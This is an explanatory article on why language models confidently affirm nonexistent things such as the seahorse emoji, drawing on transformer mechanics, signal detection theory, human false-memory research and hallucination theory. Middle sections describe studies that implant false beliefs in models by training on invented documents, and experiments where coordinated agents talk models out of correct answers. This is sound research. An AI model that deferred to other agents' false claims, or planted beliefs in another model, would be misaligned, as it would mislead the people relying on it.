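# How language models handle confident belief in entities that do not exist

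## What it means for a model to believe in something that does not exist

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous body of writing and produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of the things they name are real, but sometimes a model recommends a software package or cites a paper that does not exist, in the same confident tone it uses for real ones.

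The best-known case is harmless. In *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*, an article for the news site Futurism, Victor Tangermann describes asking Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 whether a seahorse emoji exists. The model answered yes and printed a unicorn, then tried to correct itself and printed a wave. It apologised, attributed the errors to its unreliable display of emojis, and repeated that the standard emoji set definitely contains a seahorse.

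The seahorse emoji does not exist. The Unicode Consortium, which gives every character and emoji a number so that all devices can display it, has never approved one. A proposal for one failed in 2018, according to the researcher Theia Vogel, quoted in the blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025). *What's New In Unicode 18.0* (Broni, 2026) lists a pickle and a lighthouse in the latest batch, approved on 16 September 2026, but no seahorse. The five draft candidates for 2027 in *Draft Emoji List for 2027/2028 Unveiled* (Broni, 2026) don't include one either.

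A *nonexistent entity* is an emoji, package, paper, term, person or event that does not exist, though its name is plausible. Whether an item qualifies can depend on the date. A model that said in 2025 that there was a pickle emoji was wrong, but would be right today. An item can also appear in genuine documents without being real. Broni recalls an apple core emoji that appeared in a draft list but was dropped before release.

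### A definition by behaviour

A *false existence belief* is a model's disposition to affirm, describe or use a nonexistent entity without expressing doubt. In its strongest form, the model does all three and keeps to its answer when the user asks again. Claude Sonnet 4 affirmed that a seahorse emoji exists, tried to use it by printing it, and still affirmed it after two failures. It did not describe the emoji, for example by giving its colour or year of release. A single "yes" is weaker evidence of such a belief, because a model's output is partly random and it may answer "no" on the next attempt.

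Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, turned criteria much like these into tests. They planted false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, not 350 °F. They tested whether the model used the fact unprompted in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept to the fact while a second model argued against the fact for four turns. They also compared the model's internal activity on planted claims with its activity on true ones.

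When the researchers planted a fact only by stating it persuasively in the model's instructions, the model used it in tasks but often gave it up when challenged. When they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, it usually kept the fact when challenged. Even then, a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A belief of this sort therefore comes in degrees, and whether it shows can depend on how the question is asked. Nobody deliberately planted the belief in a seahorse emoji, so the success rates for planted facts do not apply to it, but the same tests can be used.

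A false existence belief is a model's standing tendency to hallucinate about one particular item, where a *hallucination* is a confident incorrect statement. The definition applies whether the model invents details to go with the name (confabulation) or overlooks a false assumption in the question (a semantic illusion). It excludes *abstentions*, which are responses that decline to answer, call the item unknown or say that it does not exist. A model that lacks information about a package and says so is therefore abstaining. The definition also excludes a hedged guess, such as "there may be such a package, but check the registry", because it tells the reader that the answer is uncertain.

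Fiction and deception are harder to separate from belief, because in both a model may describe an unreal thing fluently and without hedging. Fiction can be identified by how the model answers outside the story. A model that writes a tale about a seahorse emoji but denies that one exists when asked plainly afterwards has no false belief. To deceive, a model must lead someone to accept the item as real while treating it as unreal in its other behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that whether a model is deceiving depends on what it believes, and that context shifts a model's beliefs far more easily than a person's or an animal's. Models also tend to treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part, so a tester who opens with "you are a designer presenting the new seahorse emoji" may have prompted a piece of fiction. It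 is safer to ask in several separate conversations, in different words and without setting a scene. Little in the Futurism exchange suggests deception, since the model labelled its own unicorn as a mistake.

### What the word "belief" commits one to

The word "belief" implies less in philosophy than in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes belief as, roughly, the attitude of taking something to be the case, which requires no active reflection. People believe that they have heads without thinking about it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most theorists expect a belief to guide action and to be treated as settled in reasoning.

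In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel identifies belief with a pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to act and react as such a believer typically would, such as by going to the fridge when they want a beer and feeling surprised if it is empty. The definition of a false existence belief includes dispositions to act, like going to the fridge, but not dispositions to feel, like surprise, and it implies nothing about consciousness. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers calls states of this kind in models "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether they are beliefs in the full sense.

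In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether the word "belief" adds anything to a list of a model's answers. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players must work out who is secretly the wolf) and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, some of them probabilities and others decisions or bets. They assumed that all 16 depended on a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

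In Smolin and Wilder's study, predictions about highly capable models put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. When we say that a model believes something, we therefore predict that if it affirms an item under one wording, it will probably affirm it under another and act accordingly. This doesn't require a sentence stored somewhere inside the model, and a sceptic can accept every number in the study while denying that the model really believes anything. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs shift as it reasons through a problem, so a model may falsely believe that something exists in one conversation but not in the next. Their cases concerned uncertain events rather than the existence of named things, so someone still has to check whether the prediction holds for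 emojis and packages.

### How a transformer produces a token

Most chatbots today run on a *transformer*, a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of *tokens* and writes by repeatedly choosing the next one. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have a token of their own, while rarer words and many emojis take several.

1. The model converts each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers.
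2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. In each layer an "attention" step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step processes each position separately.
3. Every layer adds its result to the vector it received. If h is the vector going into a layer and Δ the layer's contribution, then h + Δ comes out. This running sum at each token position is the *residual stream*.
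4. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. It does so with a dot product: it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The closer the match, the higher the token's score.
5. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each token's share is proportional to e raised to its score, where e is about 2.718.
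6. The program picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and starts again.

Suppose a model is asked "Is there a seahorse emoji?" and gives the token "Yes" a score of 3 and "No" a score of 1, with all other tokens negligible. "Yes" is then e² times as likely as "No", or about 7.4 times, so it has a probability of 88 per cent before the model has tried to print any emoji.

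Brian Huang explains, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, that to print a given word, a model's layers must build a final vector that resembles the output vector for that word. A seahorse emoji has no output vector to match, so the final step selects something nearby. No step uses a list of real things. Developers can connect a model to a search engine, but a model on its own can check whether something exists only if its layers have learned a way to do so.

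A language model learns in two stages. In *pretraining*, it reads a vast amount of text and tries to predict each next token, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that govern its layers, to make the actual next token more probable. This rewards predicting whatever tends to follow in writing, whether or not it is true. *Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for replies that people or automatic graders prefer. This stage strongly influences when the model expresses doubt. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, suggest that it may be one reason models seem reluctant to do so, because people tend to prefer answers without hedges and post-training fits the model to that preference.

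### Two levels: answering and monitoring

Psychologists have long studied the corresponding problem in people, who also have to judge whether they know something before they can recall it. *Metamemory* (1990), by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, describes this with two levels. The *object level* does the remembering and answering, while the *meta level* holds a simplified and possibly mistaken picture of how the object level is doing. The meta level receives information from the object level, which is called *monitoring*, and sends instructions back, which is called *control*. A student who judges that she has learned a word pair is monitoring, and if she therefore stops studying it, she is exercising control. *Metacognition* is the general name for both.

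In the seahorse emoji case, the object level supplies the idea of the emoji and an attempt to print it. Monitoring would register how well the model knows the item, and control would use that signal to determine whether the model answers, abstains or searches. The model can confidently state a falsehood either because monitoring gives no warning or because control does not change the reply in response to one.

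There is some evidence of the second kind of failure. Steyvers and Peters report a consistent finding that the probabilities a model assigns to its answer tokens separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than the confidence it states in words, so some information about whether an answer is right does not reach the reader. They add that human confidence seems to rest on a separate evaluation of one's first thoughts, while a model may form no such evaluation unless the prompt asks for one. A transformer has no component built to serve as a meta level, so the two levels refer to functions, and it is an open question which parts of the network, if any, perform the meta-level function. AI researchers also use the term "metacognition" loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that many papers apply it to any model that reviews and revises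 its output.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

One way to measure how well a model tells real items from unreal ones is to use signal detection theory, which developed around tasks such as spotting aircraft on a noisy radar screen. Each item is either real or not, and the model either affirms or denies that it exists.

| | Model affirms the item | Model denies the item |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is real** | Hit | Miss |
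| **Item is not real** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Claude Sonnet 4's claim that a seahorse emoji exists was a false alarm. If a model denies that the new pickle emoji exists because its training data predates it, that is a miss. The table has no cell for "I don't know." Counting that answer as a denial turns a cautious reply about a real package into a miss, while excluding it can make a model that rarely gives a definite answer look very accurate.

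We can learn little from the false alarm rate alone. In an invented example, a developer asks a model whether 500 real packages and 500 made-up ones exist. The model says that 450 of the real packages and 200 of the made-up ones do. The developer then builds two revised versions, each of which says that only 50 of the made-up packages exist.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Total errors |
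|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 450 | 50 | 200 | 300 | 250 |
| Sharper version | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 100 |
| Warier version | 300 | 200 | 50 | 450 | 250 |

Both versions cut false alarms by three quarters. The sharper version got better at telling real packages from unreal ones, and it still recognizes as many real packages as the original. The warier version only answers "no" more often. It rejects 200 real packages, up from 50 in the original, which cancels out the drop in false alarms and leaves its total number of errors unchanged.

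Signal detection theory has a separate measure for each kind of change. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For the original model, with rates of 90 and 40 per cent, d′ is 1.28 + 0.25, or 1.53. For the sharper version, it is 2.56. For the warier version, with rates of 60 and 10 per cent, it is 0.25 + 1.28, again 1.53. The warier version differs from the original only in its *response bias*, the general readiness to answer yes or no.

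A correct answer about one famous item is weak evidence that a model can tell real items from nonexistent ones. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* found that Google's Gemini and Meta AI correctly answered that the emoji does not exist, while GPT-5 and Claude struggled. But Gemini's reply also mentioned that AI models hallucinate this emoji, so its answer may have come from the online discussion. A model that denied the existence of every emoji would also have answered correctly.

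The same tools can measure how well a model judges its own answers, that is, whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The counterpart of d′ here is meta-d′, and Liu and colleagues describe the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ as a measure of how efficiently a system monitors itself, given how good it is at the task. A simpler measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Steyvers and Peters report 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions, where random confidence ratings would give 0.5. The model was still overconfident, because its average confidence was higher than its accuracy. This is a failure of *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers.

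## How false memories form in people and in models

People also produce confident false alarms. A *false memory* is remembering or recognising something one never encountered. Psychologists usually induce false memories in the laboratory with the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task. James Deese devised it in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott made it famous with *Creating False Memories* (1995).

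### A word that was never on the list

A participant in the DRM task hears a list such as *bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn, drowsy*. Every word brings "sleep" to mind, but "sleep" is not on the list. Psychologists call the missing word the *critical lure*.

In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of twelve words. After each list, they were asked to write down the words they remembered without guessing. They wrote down the lure, a related word that was not on the list, 40 per cent of the time, about as often as words from the middle of the list. In a later recognition test, they accepted 86 per cent of the words they had heard, 84 per cent of the lures and 2 per cent of unrelated new words. Their sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 3.1 for telling heard words from unrelated ones, but only about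 0.1 for telling heard words from lures.

In a second experiment, with fifteen-word lists, false recall rose to 55 per cent. In the recognition test, students accepted 81 per cent of the lures for lists they had tried to recall, and 79 per cent of the words that had been on those lists. For more than half of these lures, they reported a vivid memory of hearing the word.

One explanation is that hearing "bed" partly activates "sleep" in memory, as does hearing "rest", "tired" and the other words on the list, until "sleep" is as active as a word the person heard. To misremember hearing it, the person must also fail to notice that the activation came from their own associations. This explanation fits Deese's finding that the error is most common for lists whose words most readily bring the lure to mind. It also fits later experiments in which warning people about the trick reduced the error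 but did not eliminate it.

Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna explain the error by distinguishing *verbatim traces*, which preserve the exact words, from *gist traces*, which preserve their meaning. "Sleep" fits the gist of the list, so a person whose verbatim traces have faded has no reason to reject it. If this is right, people who are better at extracting gist should make the error more often. Brainerd, Reyna and Stephen Ceci (2008) reviewed experiments in which adults made it more often than young children.

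In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued that memories don't include a record of where they came from, so people infer the origin from a memory's qualities. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail, while memories of imagined ones contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. People can therefore mistake a vividly imagined event for a real one, or go on believing a rumour after forgetting that it was a rumour.

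Language models have a similar problem, because pretraining adjusts the same parameters whether the text is an encyclopaedia entry or a joke on a forum, and it keeps no record in the model of which document each claim came from. The source can still make a difference during training. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when documents conflict, models tend to favour the ones that look trustworthy.

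### Errors that many people share

The *Mandela effect* is a false memory shared by many strangers, named after the widespread false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. Deepasri Prasad and Wilma Bainbridge tested it with pictures in *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories Across People* (2022). They showed 100 adults three versions of each of 40 famous characters and logos, and asked which one was genuine. For seven of the 40, people consistently picked the same wrong version. Many chose a Monopoly Man with a monocle, for example, though he has never worn one.

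Further experiments ruled out some obvious causes. People did not look at these seven images differently from the others, and the versions they would normally come across were mostly correct. Another group made the same errors when drawing the images from memory, without being shown an altered version. It is still not known why people misremember these images and not others, but the study suggests that people can form the same false memory without copying it from one another.

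The seahorse emoji is a Mandela effect too. Theia Vogel's blog post cites a Reddit thread with hundreds of comments from people who remember one, and videos about its supposed disappearance. The emoji has never existed, and the closest it came was the proposal that failed in 2018. Someone may have seen a seahorse sticker in a messaging app and later remembered it as an emoji, which would be a source-monitoring error. Gist memory could also explain the belief, because the keyboard has a dolphin, an octopus, a squid, a lobster and a tropical fish, which suggest a seahorse much as the words in the list suggest "sleep".

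A model could have copied its belief in a seahorse emoji from people who wrote that one exists, or inferred it from the many sea animals that do have emoji. The most direct test would be to take a model with public training data, such as OLMo 2, remove every document that mentions a seahorse emoji, retrain the model and ask it whether the emoji exists. If it still answered yes, inference would be enough to explain the belief. Retraining a large model for this would be expensive, but a small one might be enough.

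An easier test would be to ask existing models about other sea creatures that have no emoji and that nobody claims to remember. If models infer that an emoji exists from related ones, they should say that many of these exist too, and they should make more such errors in categories with many emoji than in those with few. If they only copied people's claims, they should affirm the seahorse emoji and reject the rest. Until someone runs such tests, the origin of the error remains uncertain, and both inference and copying may have contributed.

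### Word lists given to language models

Several researchers have given the DRM task to models. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, put twelve word lists in the opening message of a conversation and then asked about 168 words one at a time. They tested six open-weight models with 30 variations of the prompt. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted a word that was on none of the lists.

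| Model | Lures accepted | Other new words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

People who study the same lists accept about 70 per cent of the lures. Only Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B clearly show the same effect, and it is much weaker in them than in people. Qwen2 7B accepts more lures than any other model, but it accepts other new words just as often, so its high rate reflects a general bias toward answering yes.

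In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) tested GPT-4.1 with eight lists of fifteen words. The model recognised every studied word, even when it had to solve arithmetic problems before the test. It also accepted 11.4 per cent of the lures and 5.3 per cent of non-studied words. The researchers describe this as highly consistent with the human effect. Like people, the model accepted lures more often than non-studied words, but the gap was only six percentage points, and Roediger and McDermott's students accepted lures about as often as real list words. Two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected every lure.

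A model that avoids false memories when a word list is in its prompt may still form them in other settings. With the list in the prompt, every word is still available, and the model's attention steps can compare the test word with each one. In terms of gist and verbatim traces, the verbatim trace never fades. All six models tested by de Langis and colleagues could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people can repeat about seven.

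A model's belief in a seahorse emoji comes from its parameters, and the documents that shaped them are no longer available for comparison. The DRM task also tests whether a real word is remembered as having occurred on one occasion, rather than whether a thing exists at all. A closer match would be to fine-tune a model (train it further) on many documents containing "bed", "tired" and "dream" but never "sleep", and then ask it which words the documents contained without showing them again.

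Cao and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 made errors even when it could consult the facts. They gave it a list of 980 invented facts, each placing an object at a location, then asked about these facts and about 980 false ones made by recombining the same objects and locations. Each object and location appeared in between 1 and 20 of the listed facts. As this number rose from 1 to 20, false alarms rose from 17 to 53 per cent, while hits stayed between 97 and 99 per cent.

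Psychologists use *fan* to mean the number of facts an item appears in. Human false alarms also rise with fan, and in one experiment they rose from 9 per cent at a fan of 1 to 22 per cent at a fan of 4. In ACT-R, a model of human memory based on spreading activation, the strength of the link from a cue to a fact is S − ln(fan), where S is a constant. The link is about 3.0 units weaker at a fan of 20 than at a fan of 1, which should make true facts harder to recognise. But GPT-4.1 recognised true facts equally well as fan increased. Its errors fit better with *global matching* theories, in which an item feels more familiar the more it resembles the contents of memory as a whole.

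"Seahorse emoji" is also a new combination of familiar parts, both of which occur in many other combinations. The experiment shows that a model can become more likely to accept a false combination while still recognising the true ones perfectly well. It doesn't show that belief in the emoji arose this way, because its facts were given in the prompt and used meaningless names.

### Why error-free training data still produces errors

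If a model copied its belief from people, the fault lies in its training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked what would happen if the data contained no errors at all. They proved that a model fitted to such data would still make false statements, because producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. (A separate part of their argument concerns tests that reward guessing.)

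Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random from E. A language model can take this test without further training: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as "invalid" otherwise. Call the share of wrong verdicts err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Call the share of errors in the text the model generates err. Then:

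err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration at this one threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output above the threshold and the share of real text above it.

The proof considers the two ways in which a verdict can be wrong:

1. An error lies above the threshold. Each such error has a probability of more than 1/|E|. If 10 per cent of all errors are above the threshold, the model therefore generates them more than 10 per cent of the time.
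2. A valid statement lies below the threshold. If 10 per cent of real text is below it, then about 10 per cent of a well-calibrated model's output must be below it too. Valid statements can account for very little of this output, at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|. The rest consists of errors.

In this example, the model misjudges 10 per cent of the answers in each half of the test, so err_iiv is 10 per cent. The two sources of generated errors add up to about 20 per cent, hence the factor of 2. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 per cent. If δ is 1 per cent, the model gives a wrong date at least about 18.5 per cent of the time.

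Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, the model could predict text better by raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold, and training rewards that improvement. The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable for every system, since a program that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, though it predicts text very poorly.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to have read a person's birthday to know it. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the *singleton rate*, sr. This is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. The idea goes back to Alan Turing: if one example in five is about somebody who appears only once, then about one future question in five will be about somebody who does not appear at all. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

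err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose a model trains on 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is 20 per cent. The second term is again 0.5 per cent and the third about 1.5 per cent, so if δ is zero the model is wrong at least 18 per cent of the time. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 11.8 per cent, and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8 per cent.

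The singleton bound does not directly cover nonexistent entities. It assumes that every question has one right answer besides "I don't know", but an invented person has no birthday. It also averages over questions of the kinds that occur in training, so a name that never occurs there doesn't count toward the average. The general bound is more flexible, because its set of errors can include "there is a seahorse emoji". A model that cannot tell real emoji from plausible unreal ones will produce some false statements about emoji, though the theorem doesn't determine which ones.

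Even the general bound is useless for a plain yes-or-no question. Such a question has one valid answer and one error, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the right-hand side is zero or less. For this case, the researchers prove instead that the model errs at least as often as the best classifier one could build by setting a threshold on models of the same type.

Emoji also differ from birthdays because they partly follow a pattern. "Common sea animals have an emoji" is a good rule with a few exceptions, and a model that has learned the rule but not the exceptions will get the seahorse wrong. Software package names are closer to birthdays, because a plausible name doesn't show whether anyone has registered it.

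### Implanting a false belief

Psychologists have also implanted false memories of whole events. In *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 adults a booklet with four stories about their childhood. Three were true and came from a relative, but the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall at around age five, was false. Seven of the 24 said they remembered the false event fully or in part, and six still did in later interviews. When Gillian Murphy and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 123 people, the rate was 35 per cent.

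Slocum and colleagues planted their false facts in a comparable way. They first wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact was true. Another model then used the description to write invented news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents. Training on these varied documents made the belief spread to related questions better than training on paraphrases of the description. Editing the model's parameters directly to change single statements mostly failed to produce a coherent belief.

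The 24 planted facts included invented events, technical falsehoods (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air) and claims that contradict basic science. Most of the plausible ones survived challenges, while the absurd ones were easily dislodged. Kathy Pezdek and colleagues (1997) found something similar in people, who were more likely to falsely remember getting lost as a child than receiving an enema. A seahorse emoji is also plausible, since it doesn't contradict anything else a model has learned about emoji.

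People and models reacted differently to a warning. Loftus and Pickrell eventually told their participants that one of the four stories was false and asked which, and 19 of the 24 correctly picked the mall story. Slocum and colleagues told their models that recent training had taught them something false and that they should answer from common sense. This warning reduced belief only slightly. Letting Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, think for up to 1,200 tokens didn't help much either. The comparison is rough, because the participants had only four stories to choose from, while the models had to work out for themselves what was false.

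Implanted beliefs, however, differ somewhat from natural ones. Slocum and colleagues used *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true, but probes trained on a mixture that included other implanted facts could pick out all but the most plausible falsehoods. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that the kind of finetuning used to implant facts alters a model's activity even on the first few words of random text, enough to reveal what the finetuning was about. Results from implanted facts may therefore not carry over fully to beliefs that a model learned in pretraining.

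Implanting one false fact can also weaken a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) made 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They then asked whether various things were real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the model's next token. The list included real things, such as the mineral olivine, and things invented for the test, such as "orrenite" and the "Ondari River".

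| | Average probability of "real" before training | After training on one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Real things | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| Well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| Invented things | 0.8% | 34.3% |

The models' judgement became worse mainly for plausible names they had never seen. They did not start to doubt real things, and they still recognised famous fiction as fiction. These results come from a small model answering without reasoning, so the effect may be weaker in larger models. Still, they suggest that confident documents about untrue things can teach a model those falsehoods and may also make it more willing to accept unfamiliar names in general.

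The same study found that a model treats a falsehood in its prompt differently from one it was trained on. When Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in the instructions of the original Qwen3-8B, the model maintained it through two objections in only 0.6 per cent of conversations. They also translated the vectors in the model's middle layers into the words closest to them. Words such as "false" and "wrong" often appeared for false facts in the prompt, but almost never for true facts or for a falsehood the model had been trained on. However, Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probes classified many falsehoods in prompts as true, so the internal evidence is mixed.

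Training can also make a model keep accepting facts given in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned a model on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, with the relevant fact at the top of each document. The model then also accepted new facts placed in the same position in its prompt, and it maintained them through both objections 47 per cent of the time.

### When other models supply the falsehood

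AI models working on a task together as agents can also talk one another into errors. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then again after reading a conversation in which other agents argued for a particular wrong answer. The researchers counted how many of each model's correct answers became wrong.

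When a group of agents simply agreed with one another, GPT-5 lost 27 per cent of its correct answers, Claude 4 Sonnet 15 per cent and Qwen3-235B 67 per cent. Most models did worse when the agents played distinct roles, such as an expert who endorses the error or a doubter who is later persuaded. Claude 4 Sonnet lost 35 per cent in that case. Adding role-playing agents strengthened the effect up to a group of six. With nine or more, models made fewer errors than they had alone, perhaps because a group that large and well coordinated looked suspicious.

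This is closer to conformity than to a Mandela effect, as Xu and colleagues call it. On general knowledge, the models answered only 9 per cent of questions wrongly when alone, but they lost 48 per cent of their correct answers after hearing from a group. They evidently had the right information and gave way to the others. In the test of "long-term memory", the model received a summary of the conversation in a new prompt, and its parameters did not change. With the group that simply agreed, GPT-5 lost only 3 per cent of its correct answers in this test, while Qwen3-235B still lost 48 per cent. A false claim can therefore outlast the conversation that produced it, without any change to the model, if an agent saves the claim in its notes.

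## How a model judges whether it knows a name

If a model fails to detect that a name is new, it can describe a nonexistent item even when its training data contained no false claims about that item. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people judge whether they know something and when those judgments are wrong.

### The feeling of knowing

Someone who can't recall an actor's name may still be sure that they would recognise it. This judgment is the *feeling of knowing*. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested how accurate it is, with a method that psychologists still use:

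1. Participants try to answer general-knowledge questions.
2. For each question they fail, they judge whether they would recognise the answer.
3. They take a multiple-choice test on the questions they failed.

Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) give the example of a question about the largest planet in the solar system, with Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter as the choices. If the feeling of knowing is accurate, people who cannot recall the answer but feel that they know it should pick Jupiter more often than people who feel that they don't. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, Hart found that the feeling was a fairly good guide to which answers people would recognise. Later experiments gave the same result for newly memorised material, and people with stronger feelings did better on the test.

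Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory even when they cannot retrieve it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which lists every file so that a user can check for one without opening it. Such a monitor would be an excellent defence against belief in nonexistent entities, because it would find no memory of them unless someone had planted a false one.

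But Nelson and colleagues found a pattern that such a monitor does not explain when they separated questions people had left blank from those they had answered wrongly. The feeling of knowing predicted recognition well for blanks, but for wrong answers it either did not predict recognition or predicted slightly worse recognition. A person who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia may still have "Canberra" somewhere in memory, and a monitor that detects right answers should detect it. The feeling seems to depend instead on what the person has already come up with.

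### Familiar questions and partial answers

People may instead judge by how familiar the question is. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, had people practise multiplication problems such as 23 × 27. Before solving each one, participants quickly judged whether they could recall the answer or would have to compute it. The researchers separately varied how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw the parts. The judgments followed exposure to the parts more closely than knowledge of the answer. Someone who has often seen 23 and 27 in other problems may therefore feel they know 23 × 27 without ever having worked it out.

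Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, tested separately how familiarity and memory affect the feeling of knowing. Participants learned pairs of words and later tried to recall the second word when they saw the first, the cue. Some had produced the second word themselves during learning, which improved their recall but did not strengthen their feeling of knowing. Before learning the pairs, participants had rated half of the cues for pleasantness, which strengthened the feeling of knowing without improving recall. The researchers concluded that the feeling grows stronger when the cue is more familiar, but not when the answer is easier to retrieve.

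Koriat proposed that people judge whether they know something by how much comes to mind when they try to remember it, whether right or wrong. He calls this *accessibility*. In his first experiment, 30 students saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second each. After each string, they named ink colours for 18 seconds, then reported as many of its letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter, but nothing for that string if any letter was wrong, which discouraged guessing. They then rated their chance of recognising the string from 0 to 100 and tried to pick it out of eight strings.

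| Letters reported | Average feeling of knowing | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

The table counts all reported letters, right and wrong. Koriat then compared reports with the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. In 19 of 20 comparisons, reports with more wrong letters came with a stronger feeling of knowing, and in 15 of 19 they came with worse recognition. Two students each reported four letters that were all wrong, because they had repeated the string from the previous trial. Their average feeling of knowing for these reports was 90.

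The feeling was still accurate overall, because 88.8 per cent of the letters people reported were correct. In Koriat's account, the amount that comes to mind about something people have learned is a good guide to what they know, because most of it is true, so they do not need a monitor that detects the right answer.

Judging whether you know something by how readily an answer comes to mind should fail when most of what comes to mind is false. Koriat's *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (1995) tested this with general-knowledge questions that differed in how readily they brought an answer to mind and how often that answer was right. The feeling of knowing was strong for questions that readily produced answers, whether or not people could later recognise the right one. For misleading questions, which mostly produced wrong answers, a stronger feeling either did not predict recognition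 or predicted worse recognition. Questions about a nonexistent entity are an extreme case, because any specific detail that comes to mind must belong to something else, yet it can still make the person feel that they know the entity.

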